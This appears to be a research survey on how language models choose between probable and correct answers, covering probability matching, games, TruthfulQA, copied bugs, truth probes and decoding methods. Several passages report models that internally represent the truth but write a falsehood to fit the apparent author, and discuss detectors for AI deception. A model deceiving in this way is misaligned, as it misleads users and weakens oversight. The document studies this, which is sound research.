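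The results were less clear-cut in their test with three options, which had requested probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The share of responses that gave the 50% option ranged from 0% to 100% across five models, so some models reliably gave an answer other than the most probable one.

Another prompt described a genetics problem in which the best policy is to assign a piece of RNA to gene A 40% of the time and gene B 60% of the time. All five models worked out these proportions correctly but almost never answered A.

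This inability seems to come largely from post-training. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) found that Alpaca, an early Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was further from the requested distribution than its base model. The base models weren't good at the task either, especially when it involved generating sentences with specified probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied models that stand in for people in opinion surveys. In every model family where they could make the comparison, the instruction-tuned model did worse than its base model, and the gap widened with each stage of post-training.

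The tuned models could still describe the distribution of human responses when asked for all of it at once. Compared with real survey data, these descriptions had less than half the error of many separate answers. The models therefore still contain information about how people answer, although their individual answers don't reflect it.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) repeated the basic test on six newer models with nine requested probabilities between 1% and 99%. Every choice came from a new conversation. Foster varied the letters labeling the options and the order of the options, collecting 480 choices per probability from each open-weight model and 120 from each commercial one. The temperature was 1 wherever the company allowed it to be set. In a separate round, all six models could also use a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

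A model that followed the instructions exactly would pick the less likely option in 17.3% of its choices, averaged over the eight unequal probabilities. The table shows what the models did when they reasoned before answering.

| Model | Less likely option, no tool | Less likely option, random-number tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 17.5% |
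| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 17.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.2% | 17.4% |

Reasoning made the choices less random. Without it, Nemotron picked the less likely option 38% of the time, because it favored whichever option's probability the prompt stated first, even when that probability was 1%. Gemma 4 behaved like a maximizer even without reasoning, giving the more likely option in all 23,040 of its immediate answers to prompts with unequal probabilities, across several temperatures.

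In another condition, models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier ones. Some models then filled a quota, much like the students who decided in advance how many of 20 marbles to call green. When asked to choose an option one third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent random choices would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48.

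### Games and bandits

Always picking the more likely option is wrong when a model is told to randomize, but it is the best policy when only correct predictions count. In a game from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a player sees ten red and blue boxes and bets on the color of the box that hides a coin. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, chose the more common color nearly every time, whether the split was 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. The 120 people who played the same game chose it less consistently, especially at 6 to 4.

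This habit is a weakness in matching pennies, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Foster used an uneven version in which the Row player wants both sides to match and earns *k* times the base prize if both pick the first option, called Top for Row and Left for Column. Raising *k* makes Top more attractive, but Row should still play it exactly half the time, because Column's prizes haven't changed and a 50/50 split leaves Column with nothing to gain from favoring either choice. Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*.

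At *k* = 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their games when they reasoned before choosing. People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, choosing Top 96% of the time. At *k* = 2, where the two options are equally attractive to Row, the average share of Top was close to the ideal 50%, but only because Foster had switched the order of the options in half of the prompts. Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in all 1,440 games, and the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360.

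Foster also read a random sample of 68 responses. In every sampled response from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and from Claude Haiku in the Column role, the model calculated the right proportions and then argued for a single choice. The random-number tool helped only when models used it. Haiku used it in nearly every game, while Gemma 4 used it in 7% of the games with a raised prize. An opponent who had studied past choices could still gain 4% to 14% against four of the six models.

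In bandit tasks, by contrast, the player has to learn the odds from experience. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, that sometimes yielded gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials under each of four decoding settings, with temperatures from 0 to 2.

When planet X paid off 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95–98% of trials at temperature 0. Matching the payoff rates would have meant choosing X 75% of the time. But the models almost always tried X first, so the design favored the right answer. When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models still favored one. In 90–97% of runs at temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100, often because an early payoff had reinforced the first choice. Higher temperatures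 changed these results less than one might expect, except that Gemini's share of correct choices in the 75/25 game fell to 65% at temperature 2.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured where models lie between matching and maximizing. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. From the evidence, one can calculate the probability *p* that each button is the biased one. Apart from fixed biases and imperfect memory, the fitted model assumes that a player names each button with a probability proportional to

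*p*^κ

At κ = 0 the player ignores the evidence, at κ = 1 the player matches, and a large κ amounts to maximizing. (κ works like the inverse of temperature.)

The weakest models had a κ near zero, so they did worse than matching. Extended reasoning usually raised κ, and the best reasoning models came close to maximizing in their final choice. The button GPT-5 named after 15 rounds had an average probability of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. Several reasoning models used the evidence at least as well as the 50 human players, although people were better at deciding which button to try next. Post-training alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model acts on the most probable answer when it has to work out the probabilities itself.

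### Repeating an answer and being right

In many of these games, the prompt states the odds, so the model only has to compare two numbers to choose the better option. Factual questions don't come with such numbers, and models' answers to factual and exam questions vary between attempts, particularly after long reasoning. Models therefore probably give their most common answer less consistently elsewhere than they do in these games.

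Giving the same answer consistently is also no evidence that the answer is good. When two options were equally good, models settled on one because of its position in a list or an early lucky payoff. A slight preference from training for one date or surname over another could become a fixed answer in the same way.

The calibration results don't show how much harm this does. Suppose a calibrated base model gives its favorite answer 70% of the time on a set of questions with two possible answers each. Its accuracy would be 58%. If post-training made it give the same favorite every time, its accuracy would rise to 70%, but a calibration plot would show severe overconfidence because the model would give that answer 100% of the time. A model that had switched to a worse answer and always gave it would look overconfident too. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the favorite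 answers of the base and post-trained versions question by question.

Even that comparison wouldn't explain why a model favors a wrong answer. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test that draws up to 32 responses per question, treats variation among them as a sign of unstable answers, not as direct evidence about a model's internals. Agreement among all 32 responses isn't direct evidence about the internals either. A model that always names the same wrong city may have learned from texts that mostly name it, or it may have seen no relevant text and settled on a plausible guess, or post-training may have created the preference. Outsiders also often don't know all of a commercial model's decoding settings. Questions about popular misconceptions avoid part of the problem, because researchers know which false answer people often write.

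## False answers that a model has the information to reject

A model may repeat a popular misconception because it hasn't learned the correct answer, or because the prompt made the misconception the more likely text even though the model had learned the correct answer.

### Guessing who is writing

To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the US Centers for Disease Control, which states that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, with the conspiracy site InfoWars, which claims that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. If a prompt reads like an InfoWars article, the false claim may be the better prediction, even if the true one appeared far more often in the model's training data.

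The 70/30 example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two thirds of the people who mention Australia's capital are careful writers, who put Canberra 95% of the time, and one third are careless writers, who put it 20% of the time. Together they write Canberra in 70% of texts. Suppose also that a prompt contains spelling mistakes that are eight times as common among careless writers. The odds that the writer is careful drop from 2:1 to 1:4, and the probability of Canberra drops to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20%, or 35%. With greedy decoding, the model would then answer Sydney every time. After a prompt that is eight times as common among careful writers, the probability of Canberra would rise to about 91%, even though the model has the same information about Australia in both cases.

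Joshi and colleagues tested this idea on a small model that they trained only on equations, each of which began with a symbol for its author. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. Accurate authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and inaccurate authors used it at most 20% of the time.

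The model then had to complete equations by new authors, using an operator that those authors had not yet used. If the training data included a group of authors who were accurate on all four operators, the model gave true answers for an accurate newcomer and false answers for an inaccurate one. In another version, each author in the training data was accurate on only two operators. The model then tended to answer falsely even for the most accurate newcomer, because the training author most like the newcomer was wrong about that operator. So a model can infer accuracy from context only if accurate authors have something in common.

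Joshi and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for particular information in the model's internal activity just before it wrote its answer. For the least accurate of the new authors, one probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time and another recovered the false answer 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded only 48% and 25% of the time. The model seems to have computed both answers and produced the one that fit the author. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can represent the truth and write something else. However, real text seldom comes with a symbol for its author, and the true answers here were no harder to compute than the false ones.

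### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a false belief. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood in the training text. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet.

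Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one sixtieth of its size. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so random sampling can't explain these answers. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, which suggests that they had learned the myths as well as the facts.

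The 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use. For just over half of the test, Lin and colleagues threw out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. Answers like "No comment" also count as truthful, which helps models that say little. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Other prompts made GPT-3 more or less truthful but didn't significantly change the share of answers that were both. A better prompt therefore mostly made GPT-3 commit to an answer less often, and drew out few correct answers that it wasn't already giving.

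*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update by the test's creators, reports that by early 2025 models, even base models, no longer became less truthful as they got larger. The decline should have continued if larger models only got better at reproducing what people write. On the new version, which offers one true and one false answer, the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level. Base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training seems to explain part of the improvement. The creators were less sure how base models would do when writing their own answers.

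*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared published scores for 63 base models. Among eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, those that did better on a test of everyday reasoning did worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was positive. The size at which it changed from negative to positive ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and some families trained on carefully selected text showed no decline. These sizes are rough because each family has only a few models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did badly on TruthfulQA in 2021.

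Nobody has established why the trend reversed. Training data may now contain fewer myths. Larger models may also be better at recognizing the kind of text in which a question appears. For example, someone who writes "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is often about to explain that it doesn't. Developers may also have used TruthfulQA, or questions like it, to guide post-training.

Cues in the answer choices can also inflate multiple-choice scores. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version was meant to fix this, and models' scores on the two versions were closely related, so the models probably weren't exploiting the flaw much. But *judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, including an answer's length and whether it opens with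 a negation, still help distinguish true answers from false ones in the new version.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Computer code allows a cleaner test because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code. In one experiment, researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each after three worked examples. In one condition the examples were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little.

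Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. They also got better at recognizing the kind of code they were continuing. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that buggy code is probably more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs, which can make a bug the better prediction.

The same model did better after clean examples, so its failures after buggy ones can't all come from a lack of skill. The buggy examples might have confused the model because they were unusual. The Codex paper considers this unlikely to matter much, since public code is full of such mistakes, but it didn't test that explanation separately. The experiment also used a low sampling temperature of 0.2, so most of the extra bugs probably came from a change in the model's probabilities rather than random sampling.

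In a later test with real bugs, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, complete code at places where programmers had previously made mistakes. On average, the models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones (149 and 151). GPT-4 was right 12% of the time, compared with 30% on ordinary code. Lower accuracy is expected, since places where people make mistakes are presumably harder. The stronger evidence that the models were repeating errors is that 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones, because a model that merely found the code hard could have gone wrong in many other ways. The near-even split looks like probability matching, but we can't tell whether it is without knowing how often each version appeared in the training data.

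### Correct answers that look improbable

A model can also go wrong when nobody has written the false answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 tasks in which the prompt determines a single correct answer. One was to decode a message by moving each letter 13 places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It also counted 30 letters in a list of 29, perhaps because people write the number 30 much more often than 29.

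McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so it wouldn't matter how common the correct answer was. But suppose the model decodes imperfectly, and its reading of the cipher favors the correct string over a more natural sentence by 1,000 to 1. If the natural sentence is a million times more common as text, the combined odds still favor it by 1,000 to 1. In one example with a less common cipher, the message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, but after that the model seems to have written whatever sounded natural.

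These results don't prove that GPT-4 had the correct answer and overrode it. The 51% may overstate its ability to decode, since a model that has worked out half the letters of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for these models. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), found the same tendency in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

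Training a model to reason reduces the problem. The same team tested o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model decoded the most probable messages 92% of the time and the least probable 47% of the time. It also wrote more reasoning before giving improbable answers. Working step by step gives a model stronger evidence from the prompt, so it relies less on its expectations about ordinary text.

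*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports tests of newer models on 360 planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. The models did worse when meaningless names replaced the meaningful words in the tasks, although Gemini remained competitive with the best programs. Unfamiliar text therefore still makes a task harder, but some of the loss may come from removing useful hints in the names.

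### Truth in a model's internal activity

If a model represents the truth while writing something false, researchers may be able to find the truth inside the model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed 11 models examples with consistently wrong labels, then had them classify new texts, for example by labelling financial news as positive or negative. For each layer, they calculated the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

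Examples with correct and incorrect labels led to similar accuracy up to a certain layer, after which accuracy diverged sharply. With incorrect labels, the full GPT-J model (an open model with 6 billion parameters) was right 37.4% of the time, compared with 47.7% when the layers after the 16th were removed. Removing those layers made little difference with correct labels. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, at about 3 percentage points and 1 point respectively.

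Halawi and colleagues traced much of the drop in accuracy to attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. Some heads in late layers copied the wrong labels of similar examples. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, and barely reduced accuracy after correct ones.

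The early layers may give the right answer only because they have not yet picked up the pattern in the examples, so their accuracy does not establish that the last layers overrode what the model had correctly worked out. Someone who deliberately swaps the labels might also want the model to copy them, in which case the late layers produce the intended output.

Joshi and colleagues studied misconceptions directly, using Alpaca and TruthfulQA. A probe that read only Alpaca's activity on the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with a score of about 65% on a measure called F1, which was better than chance. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts:

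| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, automated judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA questions | 74% | 58% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA questions | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model about climate, so the improvement suggests that Alpaca already had many of the correct answers and that fine-tuning changed which answers it gave. Some of the improvement may instead come from learning to answer "no", which a model can learn quickly and which is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

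Internal signals of truth may become clearer in larger models. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) used internal activity to pick out truthful answers, with 70% accuracy in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 78% in a 9-billion-parameter one. This method was consistently more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest probability under the model. At least on these tests, the models had information about truth that their answer probabilities didn't fully reflect.

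### True, or just widely believed?

A probe is trained on statements that people have labeled true or false. If most of the true ones are also widely believed, it may learn to detect what people commonly say. It would then work well on statements about capital cities but fail on myths, where it would be most useful. Testing it on misconceptions helps, but doesn't prove that it detects truth. Joshi and colleagues define truth as what most experts agree on, so a probe that detected expert opinion would pass their test. Such a probe would still be valuable against folk beliefs, though it couldn't reveal errors that the experts share.

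Probes can also pick up style. Any method that compares TruthfulQA answers might use surface features that distinguish the true answers from the false ones. The probe that was given only the questions couldn't use those features, but Joshi and colleagues think it may have responded to the style of a question or to false assumptions in it. They say it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truth is without knowing what the features are.

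Detectors for deliberate lies have similar problems. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which makes it hard to measure how well any detector works. Anthropic notes that earlier detectors often failed on kinds of lies unlike those used to build them.

Researchers could instead ask the model whether it believes its answer, but its reply is more generated text. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models mostly recognized that these sound absurd, but their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule instead of working out what the speaker believed. How often a model repeats an answer is better evidence of its confidence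 because it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself.

### Are hallucinations weak guesses?

Many false answers concern obscure facts rather than popular myths. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to guesses in an exam. A student who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could write "John Smith", the name of about one American in 10,000, but most students would be too embarrassed. Alexander argues that models guess anyway because training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, and that post-training then makes them guess less.

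Alexander also claims that the model is somewhat aware of what it is doing, since researchers see internal features related to deception become active while a model is making something up. Alexander considered calling these answers lies but decided against it because the model has no better answer to give.

Alexander's account of training is only partly right. As a reader points out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a model in pretraining gives every possible token a probability rather than guessing a single word. A model that gave "John Smith" a probability of one in 10,000 would be doing what pretraining rewards. The guess appears only when the software has to choose an answer. Alexander's description fits later training and tests that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

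There is good evidence that models often contain information about how reliable a guess is. Base models usually give their less reliable answers less often, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked repeatedly for the same person's birthday. After post-training, how often a model repeats an answer is a less dependable sign of its reliability, because many models repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

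The claim about deception is harder to support. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes one such lie detector. Researchers asked a model to answer questions truthfully and then with a lie, and looked for a pattern of activity that distinguished the two. This pattern could represent an intention to deceive, but it could also represent playing a role or writing a sentence that the model rates as unlikely to be true. Any of these might be active when the model makes a weak guess. A commenter also mentions brain-imaging studies that found differences between true and false memories even when people sincerely believed both.

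Researchers could test Alexander's interpretation by comparing guesses that a model states as fact with equally weak guesses that it labels as guesses. If the "deception" signal were just as strong in both, it would probably be tracking uncertainty.

### Three causes of a false answer

Alexander's essay describes a model that is uncertain and guesses. The buggy code and the arithmetic experiment show a model that has a better answer but gives a worse one. A model may also have learned a falsehood so thoroughly that it has no better answer. Any of these causes can produce the same wrong sentence, but they should lead to different results in experiments.

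| Cause | Example | Asking many times | Making the prompt look like careful writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the truth but says something else | Copying a bug from the prompt | Often the same error | Usually corrects the answer |
| The model is uncertain and guesses | An obscure birthday | Different answers, unless decoding or post-training fixes on one | Doesn't supply the missing fact |
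| The model holds the false belief | A myth that nearly all its sources repeat | The same error | Makes little difference |

The prompt gave GPT-4 enough information to decode the cipher, but GPT-4 may never have worked out the answer. On TruthfulQA, prompting alone produced few additional correct answers from GPT-3, while fine-tuning produced many from Alpaca. Some answers may therefore be present in a model but hard to elicit with a prompt, so a failed prompt doesn't prove that the model holds a false belief.

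An internal truth signal is least useful when the model's belief is false. If a model's training data names only Sydney as the capital of Australia, probes should mark "Sydney" as true, and the model will give that answer without any sign of doubt or deception.

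## Tests of decoding methods that favor the most probable answer

When a model gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one, changing the decoding method can remove many of its errors without further training. Two options are lowering the temperature and sampling several answers to keep the most common one. Both make the most probable answer more frequent, whether or not it is true.

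The table applies them to the 70/30 example.

| Method | Correct if Canberra has 70% | Correct if Canberra has 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| One answer at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| One answer at temperature 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Majority of 5 answers at temperature 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Majority of 25 answers at temperature 1 | 98% | 2% |

In a vote among five answers, Canberra wins if it comes up at least three times. If each answer has a 70% chance of being Canberra, the chances of it coming up three, four or five times are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to about 84%.

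The right-hand column assumes that all the errors name Sydney. If the other 70% is instead spread evenly over ten wrong cities, each has 7% and Canberra has 30%. A temperature of 0.5 then raises Canberra to 65%, and 0.25 raises it to 97%. These methods can therefore favor the correct answer even if most texts are wrong, as long as no single error is more common.

### Chess models that outplayed their training data

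Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that only imitates people can do better than any of them. They used about a billion games that people played on the chess site Lichess in 2023, and trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Each model's training data included only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500 (stronger players have higher ratings). The data contained the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board.

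They first proved that sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best player in their idealized setting. Suppose that *k* players contribute equally to the data for every position, and that player *i* chooses move *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*). A model that fits the data perfectly chooses that move with probability

f(y) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y)

The average quality of the model's moves is then the average of the players' own averages, so it can't be higher than the best player's. The proof assumes that the players contribute equally. If good players contributed more to the positions they understood best, the model might outperform all of them even at temperature 1.

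A model sampled at a lower temperature can beat the best player because it no longer reproduces the players' average. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable move would beat the best player. For example, suppose five players each know the best move in a different fifth of all positions and guess among ten moves everywhere else. Each player finds the best move 28% of the time, and so does a model that samples at temperature 1. But in every position the best move has a probability of 28% and each of the others has 8%, so a model that picks the most probable move always finds the best one.

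To measure playing strength, Zhang and colleagues had each model play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model with the 1000 cap. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

They then took 100 games that the weakest-trained model had played at a temperature of 0.001 and compared each of its moves with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 from the same position. Stockfish rated the moves and estimated the chance of winning after each one.

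| Temperature | Chance of winning | Chose the best move | Chose one of the top three | Chose one of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain from the lowest temperature was only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than 5. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. Each blunder is therefore rare, so a good move can be the most common choice even if most players miss it.

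They suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, while a player rated 1500 may lack knowledge that one rated 2000 has. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' choices became less varied as the cap rose. But this comparison covers only three models and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. A model of this size may also be unable to play much above 1500 without seeing the board, since the two models that improved both ended up close to that rating.

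Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Those questions come with the relevant text, so the result mostly concerns reading mistakes. Zhang and colleagues add that removing scattered errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Writers who make different mistakes

A later experiment comes closer to factual questions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, created a large set of facts about fictional people and places, along with simulated writers. Each writer knew a fixed share of the facts and believed a random false version of each of the others, such as the wrong country or occupation. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these writers.

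At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each writer knew, so it repeated errors at about the rate found in its data. With greedy decoding and 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The writers erred independently, so they rarely gave the same false answer.

Abreu and colleagues call this skill denoising, and point out that real errors are rarely independent because non-experts often share misconceptions. A model may still do better than its sources if people write more about subjects they know, an effect Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. Suppose one writer in ten is right about a subject 90% of the time, and the other nine are right 10% of the time. If all ten write about it equally often, only 18% of their statements are true. If each writes in proportion to their accuracy, the expert produces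 half of the statements, and 50% of the total are true. The truth would be as common as the falsehood even if every wrong statement made the same false claim.

Abreu and colleagues' experiments on selection used writers who knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still became highly accurate when there were enough writers who mostly wrote about what they knew. How much this helps with real text depends on how often uninformed people stay silent, which the experiments can't show.

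They also describe skill generalization, in which a model combines facts from different people. One writer might know the town where somebody was born, and another might know which country the town is in. The model could then name the country of birth even if no writer knew both facts. Decoding can't add this ability if the model hasn't learned to combine the facts.

### Why the most probable string can be a bad answer

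Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Searching for the most probable complete response isn't necessarily better, because the most probable item in a large set can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence contains about 40 tails.

Length makes this worse, because every extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below 1. If a model gives each token of a good 50-token answer a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. If the model also gives a 0.1% probability to ending the text immediately, an empty response is about 70 times as probable as the good answer. Good answers together may still have nearly all of the probability, spread over an enormous number of strings.

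Beam search is a common way to look for probable responses. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses and extends them all. If it keeps just one, it is the same as greedy decoding. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which beam search produced repetitive text, and its output got worse as it kept more partial responses. Some software divides the log probability of a response by its length to reduce the preference for short responses.

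Greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition too. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about 2 bits per parameter. At temperature 0, 28.8% of its responses got stuck in loops and it scored 60.6%. At temperature 0.6, only 18.0% of responses looped and the score rose to 65.0%. A smaller model compressed the same way looped almost every time at both temperatures and scored only 16–17%. The compression damaged both models, so these results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would loop.

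Lowering the temperature can also increase errors when the true answer's probability is split among many wordings. Suppose 40% of texts repeat a myth in one stock phrase, and the other 60% state the truth in six equally common ways, each starting with a different word. A model that matches these frequencies would repeat the myth 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 0.5.

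Stewart (2016), in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs*, a post on the website of Stanford University's language-processing group, gives a similar example. Someone answers the question "What day of the week is it?" over several months. They say "I don't know" 30% of the time and name each of the seven days 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will say "I don't know" 30% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5, the share rises to

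0.3² / (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²) = 56.25%

although the person knew the day 70% of the time. Stewart's alternative is to choose a category first. If all seven days count as "knows the day", that category starts at 70% and rises to 84.5% at temperature 0.5. The software then picks a particular day within it.

Stewart says neither result is obviously correct, because training on log loss doesn't define which answers belong together. The person usually knew what day it was, but the model has learned only how often each day comes up, so any day it names will be right about one time in seven. "I don't know" is therefore the better answer for the model, even if a low temperature favors it only because the remaining probability is split among the days.

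### Voting on answers

In self-consistency, the software samples several responses, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. This avoids some of the problems with strings, because two responses can share an answer even if their wording and reasoning differ. The vote estimates the total probability of an answer over every line of reasoning that leads to it:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

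In the earlier example, "Sydney" was the most probable string at 30%, but three wordings of the true answer, Canberra, had a combined 70%. A vote among 25 samples would choose Canberra about 98% of the time.

Voting should help most when a model's errors vary across samples. Many individual responses from Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were wrong, but their most common final answer to a grade-school math problem was almost always right. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, voting can remove variance but not bias. For example, it can't correct a model that names the same wrong city in all 25 samples.

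Zenn and Geiping tested models from the Qwen3 series and found that giving more weight to responses the model finds more probable often did worse than counting every response equally. A response may be more probable simply because it is short and uses common wording.

Someone also has to decide which responses count as the same answer. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but harder when one response gives a date as "1854" and another as "the early 1850s", or when two essays agree on some claims and disagree on others.

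### Sharpening whole responses

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried a method between ordinary sampling and a search for the single most probable string. They raise the probability of every complete response to a power α greater than 1, then rescale so that the total is 1:

P_α(response) = P(response)^α / Σ P(other response)^α

where the sum runs over all possible responses, including the one in question. With α = 2, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

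This resembles lowering the temperature but can give a different answer. Suppose a response that starts with A can continue in only one way and has a probability of 40%, while a response that starts with B can continue in two ways, each with a probability of 25%. (We can ignore the other responses, which make up the remaining 10%.) A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each first token, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, so B is more likely. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses instead gives A 0.16 and B 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so A is more likely. This method therefore favors a probable token less if it leads only to improbable continuations.

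Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The software writes part of a response, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favors more probable text but sometimes allows less probable text. After ten attempts, it extends the response by another 192 tokens and repeats the process.

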